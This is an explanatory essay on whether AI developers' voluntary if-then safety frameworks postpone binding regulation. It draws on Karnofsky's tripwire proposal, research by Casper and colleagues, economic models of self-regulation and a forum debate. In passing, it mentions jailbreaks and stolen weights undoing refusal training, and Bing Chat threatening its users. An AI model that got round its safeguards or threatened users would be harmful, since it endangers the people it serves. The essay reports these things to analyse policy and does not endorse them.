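# Do if-then AI frameworks serve industry by postponing binding regulation?

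## If-then frameworks and the charge against them

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer names a capability that would make a future model dangerous, states the safeguards that such a model would need, and promises to hold back release, or development itself, until those safeguards are in place. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish these commitments in documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

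Most of these frameworks began as voluntary policies. California, New York and Illinois have since passed binding rules for frontier developers, while the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a November 2026 summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Critics suspect that the frameworks help to hold off federal legislation, since a company that has promised to act once danger appears can tell legislators that a law would be premature.

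### A worked example

The clearest example of an if-then commitment is one Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. No company has adopted it, and it is free of the commercial and legal aims that shape corporate policies. It concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could coach any determined user through the work would remove that protection.

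Karnofsky therefore sets the threshold (he calls it a "tripwire") at the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly describes someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field, and says "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, though in a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

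If a model has this capability, the developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice from it. The developer must also store the model where a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo that training. Even without the weights, users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor store the model, and Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

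The most direct way to test whether a model has reached the threshold would be to give reasonably talented non-experts basic equipment, textbooks, search engines and the model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. Researchers would then compare their success with that of a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky describes more practical tests. Participants could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty on a harmless stand-in. A human expert could play the part of a future model over chat, so that researchers learn where beginners fail and turn the transcripts into automated tests. The cheapest tests, and the most common when he wrote, are sets of questions on chemistry and biology.

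A low score on these simple tests is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions would probably make a poor weapons adviser. A high score proves much less, because answering questions is far easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work. Once models start to score well, the tests no longer offer reassurance, but they don't establish that the models are dangerous either. In his companion paper, Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval" for this situation, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on such a test, he argues, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

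Testers may also underrate a model because they prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or overrate it because it had memorised similar problems. A model can also overshoot the threshold between tests. To guard against this, Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, promised a new evaluation at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). The company also aimed to set a warning level a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly missed the warning level could then be scaled up fourfold before the next test and, if the estimate was right, still be below the dangerous level.

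Someone has to choose every figure in such a scheme. If a developer raised Karnofsky's 10 percent to 50, its commitment would look much the same on paper but would be triggered much later. Developers have similar discretion over safeguards. OpenAI's original framework barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and barred further development of any model whose risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguard went with which level. Karnofsky also accepts that early voluntary commitments may contain an escape clause, which lets a developer drop the commitment if a competitor that does not observe it is close to building a more capable model.

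### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections they would need, how they would test, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that they complied. Karnofsky helped with the framing. Anthropic announced its policy the same month, OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind had its own by mid-2024. Some readers soon feared that METR would appear to be offering such policies as a substitute for law, and on 26 October 2023 it changed the text to rule that out "now or in the future". In the same paragraph, METR now says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

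METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025. More than half of the frameworks dated from that year, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of those followed a pledge that companies had made at a summit in Seoul. A developer can publish a framework without making an if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies' frameworks contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, have since concluded that the first four of those companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, as Axios'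 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July.

### Voluntary promises, conditional laws and waiting for evidence

People who argue about the frameworks often run together a voluntary commitment, a law with a conditional trigger, and evidence-first policy.

A developer can rewrite or abandon a voluntary commitment, and no authority can enforce it. The prospect of public embarrassment may still deter a developer from abandoning one.

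A law with a conditional trigger may have exactly the same if-then content, but a regulator or court can enforce it. Legislators can set the threshold themselves or require each company to set its own and comply with it. The newsletter Transformer placed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, in the second group. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use, and to comply with it. The developers still largely choose those thresholds.

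Supporters of evidence-first policy hold that costly restrictions should wait until there is strong evidence of the risk they address. An if-then commitment can satisfy that demand because its costly measures take effect only when a test result triggers them, and Transformer recommended such commitments to advocates of "evidence-based" policy for this reason. But people can also call for more evidence without naming any finding that would be enough, and such a call commits nobody to anything.

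Advocates combine these positions in different ways. Karnofsky favours voluntary if-then commitments and rejects the idea that they should wait for proof. Karnofsky argues that because companies are scaling up their systems without waiting for a consensus, they should not wait for one before committing to safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, supports if-then rules but rejects voluntary ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that developers test every frontier model before release and add safeguards if they find dangerous capabilities, under standards that government sets and enforces. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes a voluntary White House agreement as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that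 leaves questions open.

Newsom is the most instructive case because he invoked evidence against one law and then accepted another. In his veto message on SB 1047, he objected to a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a group of experts, and a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a narrower bill that sought to implement the group's recommendations. Concern for evidence can also be the reason for a law. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they act late, a dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify*. The researchers value SB 53 because it compels companies to disclose information that later legislators will need. A politician's request for evidence therefore doesn't by itself show a wish to avoid regulation. It is more useful to ask what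 the politician does to obtain the evidence and what would count as enough.

### Four claims inside the charge

Transformer ended its 2024 article with the suspicion that people who invoke evidence but refuse to name triggers may care only about "forestalling any regulation at all". For safety frameworks, forestalling means adopting voluntary measures that reduce the pressure for a law. The charge against the frameworks contains four claims: developers intend delay, the frameworks cause delay whatever anyone intended, developers control the thresholds, and governments help developers. Each could be true while the others are false, and evidence that would settle one may have no bearing on another.

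Intention is the hardest to establish, since outsiders see what companies publish but rarely what their executives say to each other. Internal papers that present a framework as a way to avoid a law would be strong evidence. Consistently praising regulation in general while lobbying against each actual bill would be weaker evidence, but still meaningful. The best evidence against such an intention would be a developer's support for a particular bill, with penalties attached, when that support could affect the vote. General appeals for regulation count for less because they commit a developer to so little.

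Detailed proposals fall somewhere in between. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation (ARI 2026). Anthropic's would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legally requiring these companies to test their models and submit them to independent evaluation. A company might publish such a plan because it wants the law, or because it wants a mild law passed before a harsh one. Telling these motives apart requires comparing the company's proposal with the other bills then under discussion and looking at where it directed its lobbying.

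The claim about effects could be true even if every developer were sincere. It compares what has happened with what would have happened if the companies had published no frameworks, which nobody can observe. The nearest available evidence for it would be legislators who cite a framework as their reason for voting no, or a bill that stalls after companies make pledges while a similar bill passes where they made none. Such comparisons can never fully isolate the frameworks' effect, because elections, lobbying and rivalry with China also influence legislation. Evidence against the claim would be laws that passed sooner or more easily because legislators could build on the frameworks, as Karnofsky expects. Legislators have certainly borrowed from the frameworks to some extent. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, noted that new legislation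 increasingly builds them into its reporting requirements.

That borrowing leaves the question open, since a law can arrive promptly and still be lighter than the one it displaced. Legislators who start from company documents may produce process regulation, which governs how developers work and what they must document or report. They may then put off substantive regulation, which governs what developers may build or release. Anyone testing the claim has to specify which kind of law the frameworks are supposed to have delayed.

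Control over the thresholds is easier to check, because much of the evidence is in public documents. Readers can look up who writes a threshold, who may change it, and who decides that a model has crossed it. If the developer does all three, the claim is true of that framework. A threshold set by a public body, or an outside evaluator with the power to overrule the company's finding, would count against the claim. Binding rules do not automatically provide either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, like SB 53, has companies define their own risk tiers, as the passages METR quotes show.

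Vague wording gives companies further control, since they can interpret a loose threshold after the fact. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. The unsigned proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies, rather than developers, set hazard levels with required safeguards for each, modeled on the rules for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Karnofsky conceded in late 2024 that most thresholds had come from companies, with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. He did not blame the companies, because thorough research could have taken years. A company that controls its thresholds might also, in principle, set them strictly, so showing that it has this control would not by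 itself prove that its framework delays binding regulation.

Governments could help developers by accepting pledges where they had the votes for a law, by blocking the laws of lower-level governments, or by letting companies draft the rules. One obvious piece of evidence for such help is the White House agreement that Londono welcomed. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Laws passed over the companies' objections, or direct interference with their products, would be evidence against the charge. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the same administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, and it is hard to see how that helps the developers concerned.

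Officials' motives also complicate this claim. They may prefer pledges because they fear losing ground to a foreign rival, or because they doubt they could write a sensible rule. Either preference would suit the industry even if the industry did nothing to cause it. Regulatory capture, in which rules and regulators come to serve companies instead of the public, is a more serious finding. It requires evidence of influence, such as drafts that came from a company or a bill that officials weakened after meeting its lobbyists.

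## How critics say conditional promises postpone law

A promise to act later does not obviously stop a legislature from acting now, so critics who blame the frameworks for delay have to explain how they cause it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the fullest explanation. It argues that legislators who wait for strong evidence of danger will act too late, because the companies they might regulate have so much influence over what evidence exists.

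The three AI researchers object to a standard of proof so high that nobody can meet it until the harm has happened, not to evidence itself. Demanding such proof can delay a law just as long when the demand is sincere, and the researchers warn against assuming that everyone who makes it has the same motive. In their account, those people include Governor Newsom, several Californian members of Congress, the venture capitalist Martin Casado, and a team of mostly academic authors led by Rishi Bommasani.

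### Companies' hold on the evidence

Companies hold much of the information a regulator would want. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that occasionally turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it, according to Casper and colleagues. Because the chatbot could not directly hurt anyone, researchers who fear similar behaviour in more powerful systems could have learned from the episode at little risk, but Microsoft had no public relations reason to help them do so.

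Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily find out whether a language model openly insults a group of people, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may still link that group with unflattering ideas in subtler ways, which are much harder to measure. A regulator who counted only well-documented problems would miss these associations. Standard tests also have flaws. Casper and colleagues cite a review by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure how harmless a model is mostly reflect how capable it is.

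Some dangers leave no record before they cause harm. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Anyone who judged the shuttle only by its flight record would have grown more confident with each launch.

Critics also worry that AI companies could follow the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which promoted research that cast doubt on a danger and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. Casper and colleagues also cite Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them.

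These figures show that companies have the opportunity to distort research, but not that they do. A paper from Microsoft may be sound, and "at some point" could mean a single award or a whole career. Any distortion need not always favour the industry, since developers also publish findings that make their own models look dangerous. The argument about measurement is stronger because it would hold even if every company were honest and every researcher independent.

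Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives an example from Anthropic, which tried to establish whether its models could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. He is not a neutral witness, since he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version of its policy. In May 2025 the company activated stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it.

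The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy required the company to show that its model was safe enough, so the company activated the protections in May 2025. On the same facts, a legislature that required proof of danger before acting would still have been waiting in February 2026.

An if-then commitment gives some protection against this, because the developer says in advance which finding will be enough to require action. But the developer usually also chooses the test, runs it and decides how much of the result to publish. If the result is ambiguous, the developer decides how to interpret it. Casper and colleagues were writing about evidence-first policy, but their argument applies to a safety framework to the extent that nobody outside the company can check whether the "if" condition has been met.

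### Ignorance as a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues base their conclusion on the difference between substantive and process regulation, and it is narrower than a call for governments to restrict whatever they don't understand. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive because it limits what a manufacturer may sell, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Banning a harmless ingredient takes away something people wanted, which is a greater loss than the ink wasted on an unnecessary label.

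For that reason, the researchers accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is also a reason to adopt process rules immediately, since those rules produce the missing information.

Casper and colleagues consider a law that applies to any model whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power. They agree with critics of such laws that neither is a good measure of danger. If crossing the threshold meant that a developer could not release its model, a bad measure could do serious damage, and legislators would need a careful cost-benefit analysis and a way to revise the threshold later. If the developer only had to register the model with the government, the worst consequence of a badly chosen threshold would be unnecessary paperwork for some companies, and the government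 would learn who is building which models.

Registration is one of fifteen objectives that Casper and colleagues set out. Others would require developers to report how much computing power they use and where it is, commission an independent assessment of their models' risks, and report serious incidents promptly. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and some incentive to come forward. None of the fifteen restricts what developers may build or requires legislators to believe in any particular risk.

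The most unusual of them would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. At present, a company that writes down a danger may be creating evidence against itself. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design fault could implicate the company years later. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a precedent for companies losing in court over risks they had discussed internally. Without a duty to document dangers, companies are safer leaving them out of their records. If the law requires documentation and a judge can compare it with a competitor's, sparse records become a greater legal risk than detailed ones, and companies have a reason to look for problems.

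To the complaint that the objectives would burden developers, Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This reply is hard to reconcile with the charge that the frameworks postpone law. Here the voluntary promises make a law easier to defend, because a company can hardly call a duty unbearable after promising to do the same thing voluntarily.

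The other objection is that disclosure leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the disclosures persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. That answer should satisfy a legislator but will not reassure a company that expects its disclosures to be bad, which suggests why a developer might resist even a law that only requires paperwork.

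In February 2025 the researchers checked seven jurisdictions against their list of fifteen objectives. They judged that the European Union had met nine and partly met five more. They found that the United States had met one, by setting up a government AI safety institute, and partly met two others through measures that officials had proposed but not enacted. The American entry is now out of date, since SB 53's framework requirement comes close to the objective on plans to minimise risk.

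### How often companies ask for more proof

If demands for evidence were a standard way to stall AI regulation, they should appear regularly in accounts of the industry's behaviour. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting them in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, based on previous research into industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals and on ten months of weekly discussions of the news. The mechanisms include lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs and back, and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful about it.

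Pairs of researchers then labelled 100 news articles, working separately before agreeing on the labels. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the team had built in its own discussions. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 49 articles also contained an argument used to justify them.

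Birhane and colleagues identified eleven recurring arguments in the articles they studied. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, ranked third, and competitiveness ranked fourth, in 12. None of the eleven is a demand for more evidence. The closest is "First innovation, then regulation", the argument that regulators should let the technology mature, but it was infrequent and is more about time than proof. The preference for industry pledges over binding rules, which the researchers label "Self-regulation", was also among the less common arguments.

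On this evidence, arguments that the danger is unproven, which matter most to the charge, are a small part of how the AI industry resists regulation. Companies seem much readier to argue that a law would cost too much. Some demands for proof may be classified under other mechanisms, though, because the 27 mechanisms include playing down risks and harms.

The choice of dates may also have kept the number low. The Reuters stories come from October 2023 to February 2024, April to June 2024, and January to March 2025, which leaves out the second half of 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Casado published an essay whose title called for AI policy based on evidence. Letters and testimony about particular bills would be a better place to look for the argument than general news about summits.

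The study has other weaknesses as a measure of capture, most of which Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. The articles in the team's own collection were already about regulation and capture, so it is unsurprising that lobbying appears in 40 percent of them and only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Before comparing notes, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, so the labelling involved a lot of judgement. The researchers call their work descriptive and interpretive. They counted 249 instances that journalists had reported and the team recognised, and they make no claim about whether any tactic changed a law.

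### When a promise makes a campaign pointless

A voluntary promise can forestall a law even when everyone agrees that a danger is real, because it can remove the reason to fight for one. Economists described this long before anyone published an AI safety framework. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, an article about pollution, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that citizens who want a law must organise, inform themselves and lobby. A company that understands this can restrain itself just enough that the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the effort and expense of winning one.

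The economists treat a political campaign like a new competitor entering a market. An established firm normally deters competitors by making entry less profitable, for example by building so much capacity that prices would collapse if a rival entered. In this model, the company deters citizens by making them better off, since people who already have most of what they want have less reason to campaign for the rest.

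To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and winning it would cost them 30, for a net gain of 70. If a company offers a voluntary measure that citizens value at 71, they do better by accepting it than by campaigning, so no law passes. The company also benefits if the measure costs it less than the law would have.

If the company keeps its promise, citizens get 71 instead of the 70 a law could have provided, and nobody spends anything on a campaign. If the measure delivers only 40, citizens get 30 less than the law could have provided.

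Forestalling regulation is therefore not harmful in itself. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation, when it occurs, is a Pareto improvement (at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off) once the costs of influencing policy are included. A critic who uses their model against if-then frameworks has to show that the promise fell short or that people overvalued it when they accepted it.

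In the same example, the company benefits from a shortfall only as long as citizens fail to notice it or cannot reopen the question. Citizens who notice that they have received only 40 can go back to campaigning, because the law would give them another 60 at a cost of 30. How much the company must offer to forestall a law also depends on how hard the law is to pass. If a campaign cost 60 instead of 30, a measure worth 41 would be enough.

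If-then commitments make a shortfall unusually hard to notice. When a factory promises to cut its emissions, its neighbours can compare the promise with next year's measurements. But a developer that promises to pause at some future level of capability doesn't have to pause today, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise is sincere until a model reaches that level. By then the public may have lost years. Even after that, vague wording, which Stelling and colleagues found throughout the frameworks, can hide a shortfall.

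In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy, moving away from a commitment to pause alone if it could not make its models safe enough. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a critic whom another participant calls "Oli" described this as a meaningful breach of a promise. The critic said Anthropic employees had claimed on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text specifically allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

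In the terms of the example, some people valued the promise at 71 when its text guaranteed much less. The forestalling argument requires this, but it also requires that someone gave up on a law because of the promise. The complaint about broken trust does not show that anyone did.

Timing offers a little more support. Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led companies to release less. If safety frameworks work the same way, developers should promise more when a law seems likely and less when it doesn't. Karnofsky notes that companies introduced these policies in 2023, when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. He is disappointed by how little interest there has been since in rules strong enough to keep risks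 low. Anthropic loosened its commitments after that interest had faded.

Karnofsky does not accept that the one caused the other. He says Anthropic already knew that strong regulation was unlikely and changed the policy mainly to correct flaws in its design. For example, the old version implied that the company would have to protect its models against state-backed hackers within perhaps two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without a pause or something like it. The timing is consistent with both his account and the model.

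Other economic work reverses the causation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, examined programmes in which a government offers companies publicity and modest technical help if they meet environmental goals. He suggests that such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax infeasible. If the law in the example cost 120 to win, citizens would have no good reason to campaign for it, and a voluntary measure worth even 10 would be a gain. An observer would see a pledge and no law in both cases, but here the pledge did not prevent the law.

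Companies may also restrain themselves for reasons that have little to do with stopping legislation. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied voluntary pollution cuts, list avoiding lawsuits and boycotts and hoping for fewer inspections. They also mention that a company may cut its pollution to encourage stricter standards, which would raise its rivals' costs. An AI developer with that motive would want its framework to become law, at least in a form that its competitors found harder to follow.

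The forestalling model fits AI badly in one respect, because it assumes that people who would have campaigned for regulation accept the offer instead. ARI has not done this, and METR does not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. If the frameworks do forestall laws, they probably do so by influencing legislators, who also spend time and political capital on every bill they pass and may welcome a reason not to pass one.

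Legislators can use a weak law as the same kind of excuse. Suppose a disclosure law is worth 71 to citizens and a stricter law is worth 100. Once the disclosure law passes, the stricter one would add only 29, which is less than the 30 it costs to campaign for it, so the campaign would end just as surely as it would after a pledge. This is a problem for Casper and colleagues, whose process rules could be where legislators stop. Their best answer is that disclosure lowers the cost of the next campaign, because campaigners no longer have to find the evidence themselves. If the cost fell from 30 to 20, the stricter law would be worth campaigning for again.

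### Advocates who worked on tests instead of limits

Conditional commitments may also have delayed regulation by occupying people who might otherwise have campaigned for direct limits on AI. A critic called Oli made this argument in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Oli said that the AI safety community had to choose between two strategies about three years earlier. It could tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and press for immediate restrictions, such as limits on the computing power a company could use to train a model. Or it could seek agreement on conditional commitments, which people could support even if they doubted that future systems would be dangerous.

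The critic wrote that most of the money and talent went into conditional commitments. Some people built up evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo to develop tests for the "if", while others went to work on the "then" inside companies and governments. The critic called this "a huge waste of resources" because there were no clear capability tests, no company or country had signed up, and the few that tried anything similar had regretted it. The critic argued that advocates should now talk to policymakers directly about the danger and ask for rules that take effect at once.

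Part of this is overstated, since several companies did sign up, though some have since backed away. Still, another participant in the discussion who disagreed with significant parts of the argument conceded that the critic's view of these policies had held up better than their own.

In a reply that appears to be his, Karnofsky accepted that political support for slowing AI down had fallen well short of what he and others had hoped, and that some of the hopes behind the policies now looked untenable. But he thought this counted even more against those who had wanted an immediate pause. He had seen roughly no appetite for limits on the size of training runs or for any regulation meant to slow AI immediately, while proposals built around testing and conditional safeguards had made more headway. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake on its merits, because it would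 have deprived researchers of valuable time with more capable models and prevented almost no risk.

The critic answered that the alternative had always been direct regulation, not a sudden pause. Direct regulation could mean making developers liable for harm, halting data centre construction or requiring licences, and politicians had proposed at least the first two. SB 1047 would have introduced a good deal of direct liability, and Senator Bernie Sanders and others in Congress had called for a moratorium on data centres. The critic also counted the EU's AI Act as direct regulation, because it places duties on developers as soon as it applies, whether or not a model has crossed a danger threshold. Karnofsky, if the reply was his, said the EU's code of practice and SB 53 were laws that owed a lot to the conditional approach.

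This disagreement about labels matters because most of the same legislation could fit either label. SB 1047 combined liability rules with conditions that each company would set for itself. Its progress through the California legislature can be read as support for direct limits or for if-then rules, depending on which half of the bill one looks at.

Nobody in the discussion had good figures on how much effort had gone into conditional plans. The critic guessed that they had absorbed about 60 percent of talent and funding. The critic also claimed that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 had centered on its scaling policy, but lowered the estimate to about 15 to 20 percent when challenged. A participant who hires for METR said that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another replied with a list of fourteen METR staff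 who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have worked on a related project otherwise.

Better figures would settle only part of the dispute, because researchers who design tests for biological weapons are not necessarily good lobbyists. The diversion delayed a law only if some of them would otherwise have campaigned for one and succeeded where those who did campaign for direct limits made little progress. The critic reasonably replies that political support takes years to build and might be stronger now if more people had begun in 2023.

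There is also evidence that work on conditional commitments produced law. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California and elsewhere. The critic would not count a law like SB 53 as much of a success, because the critic judges regulation by whether it slows the growth of AI capabilities. Someone who wanted binding disclosure would say the effort had succeeded.

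## How defenders answer

Defenders of the frameworks hold two opposing views on regulation and usually need different replies to the charge of delay. Some want binding rules and see voluntary commitments as preparation for them, so they have to show that the frameworks bring those rules closer. Others believe that legislators should wait for better evidence before passing anything restrictive. They don't see delay as a fault, but they have to show that waiting is wiser than acting on present knowledge.

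### Preparing for a law

Karnofsky wants a law eventually, but in his Carnegie Endowment paper he described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping". Hardly anyone had discussed such commitments before late 2023, so a legislature that wanted to impose them would have had little experience to draw on. A company that adopts one voluntarily has to design the tests, decide how much security is enough and find out which measures are impractical. Regulators can later require the versions that worked. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company can correct such mistakes far more easily than a legislature can.

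His other argument is political. Suppose one person expects that by next year a model will be able to coach a novice through building a biological weapon, and another thinks no model ever will. They are unlikely to agree on a law restricting today's models. They may still agree on what a developer should do if such a model appears, because the worried one expects the commitment to bring safeguards soon and the sceptic expects it to require little beyond some testing.

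Their agreement may not last once the test results are in, though. Two people who started out so far apart would probably read a result in Karnofsky's "grey zone" differently, and they would then argue about whether the danger had arrived instead of whether it would. That is still some progress, because by then the tests exist and the developer has promised to act on them.

Karnofsky also sketched how voluntary practice might turn into law. For the first year or two, more companies would publish commitments and learn which procedures worked, while governments and civil society groups published their own versions. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would advise on where to set the thresholds. The focus would then shift to formal industry standards and outside audits. He thought practices could "imaginably" be mature enough for such standards in as little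 as two years or so, and policymakers could then write rules based on commitments that had proved practical. On that schedule, the earliest such rules would have come in about 2026. California passed SB 53 within that time, but the law does not prescribe particular safeguards.

In the meantime, he thought it was probably too early for governments to require specific commitments from companies. They could offer companies incentives to write their own, and ask about thresholds in hearings and letters. A critic could fairly quote this to support the charge, since one of the people who developed the idea was advising legislators to hold off. But he was advising against one kind of law, and he wrote that developers should ultimately face stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves, because voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.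 Powerful models also become cheaper to build over time, which brings in developers who have made no promises.

Transformer agreed that nobody yet knew enough to write particular thresholds into law, but wanted governments to make companies adopt commitments and keep them. Legislators who began work only when a model crossed a threshold, and then took 24 months to pass a law, might be too late. Karnofsky's timetable has a similar problem, because two years for practices to mature and two more for legislation would have delayed a law until 2028.

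The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points to a precedent in aviation, where early airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and federal rules later built on them. He also warns that rules written without such experience can work against their purpose. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to review the environmental effects of major projects. Full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years, and they have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment. Wildeford thinks companies should show that a practice works before a law requires it.

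He doubts that AI can follow aviation's path all the way, because airlines had decades to develop their standards, while AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. He also mentions the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Engineers had been building dams for a very long time by then, but it still took the collapse to make the state pass its first dam safety law. His example exposes a gap in the argument from preparation, because legislators can learn from prototypes how to write a rule without gaining a reason to pass it.

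Commitments might acquire some legal force without a new law. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often consider what similar companies do. Wildeford cites work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on how this might apply to an AI developer, for instance one whose carelessness lets its system create a damaging computer worm. If most developers test for dangerous capabilities, one that skipped the tests could struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. But courts normally award damages only after someone has been harmed, and developers that loosen their frameworks together may also lower the standard by which a court would judge them.

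### A condition that could prove the defenders wrong

After Anthropic published its first if-then policy, Paul Christiano, whom Transformer names among the pioneers of if-then commitments, wrote that such policies were not a substitute for regulation, because some developers would never adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to offer. He supported them partly because he thought they made effective regulation more likely, by giving lawmakers information about existing practice and a text to improve on, and by making it more respectable to say that serious precautions can be necessary. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they made regulation harder.

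Christiano therefore treats the charge of delay as a factual question whose answer could change his mind. His evidence was modest. He said he was no expert on policy, and he relied partly on his impression that people with more experience agreed with him. He also said he had mostly seen voluntary policies discussed when the likely alternative was less action. Oli, the critic who thinks conditional commitments diverted money and talent from direct regulation, disputes this last point.

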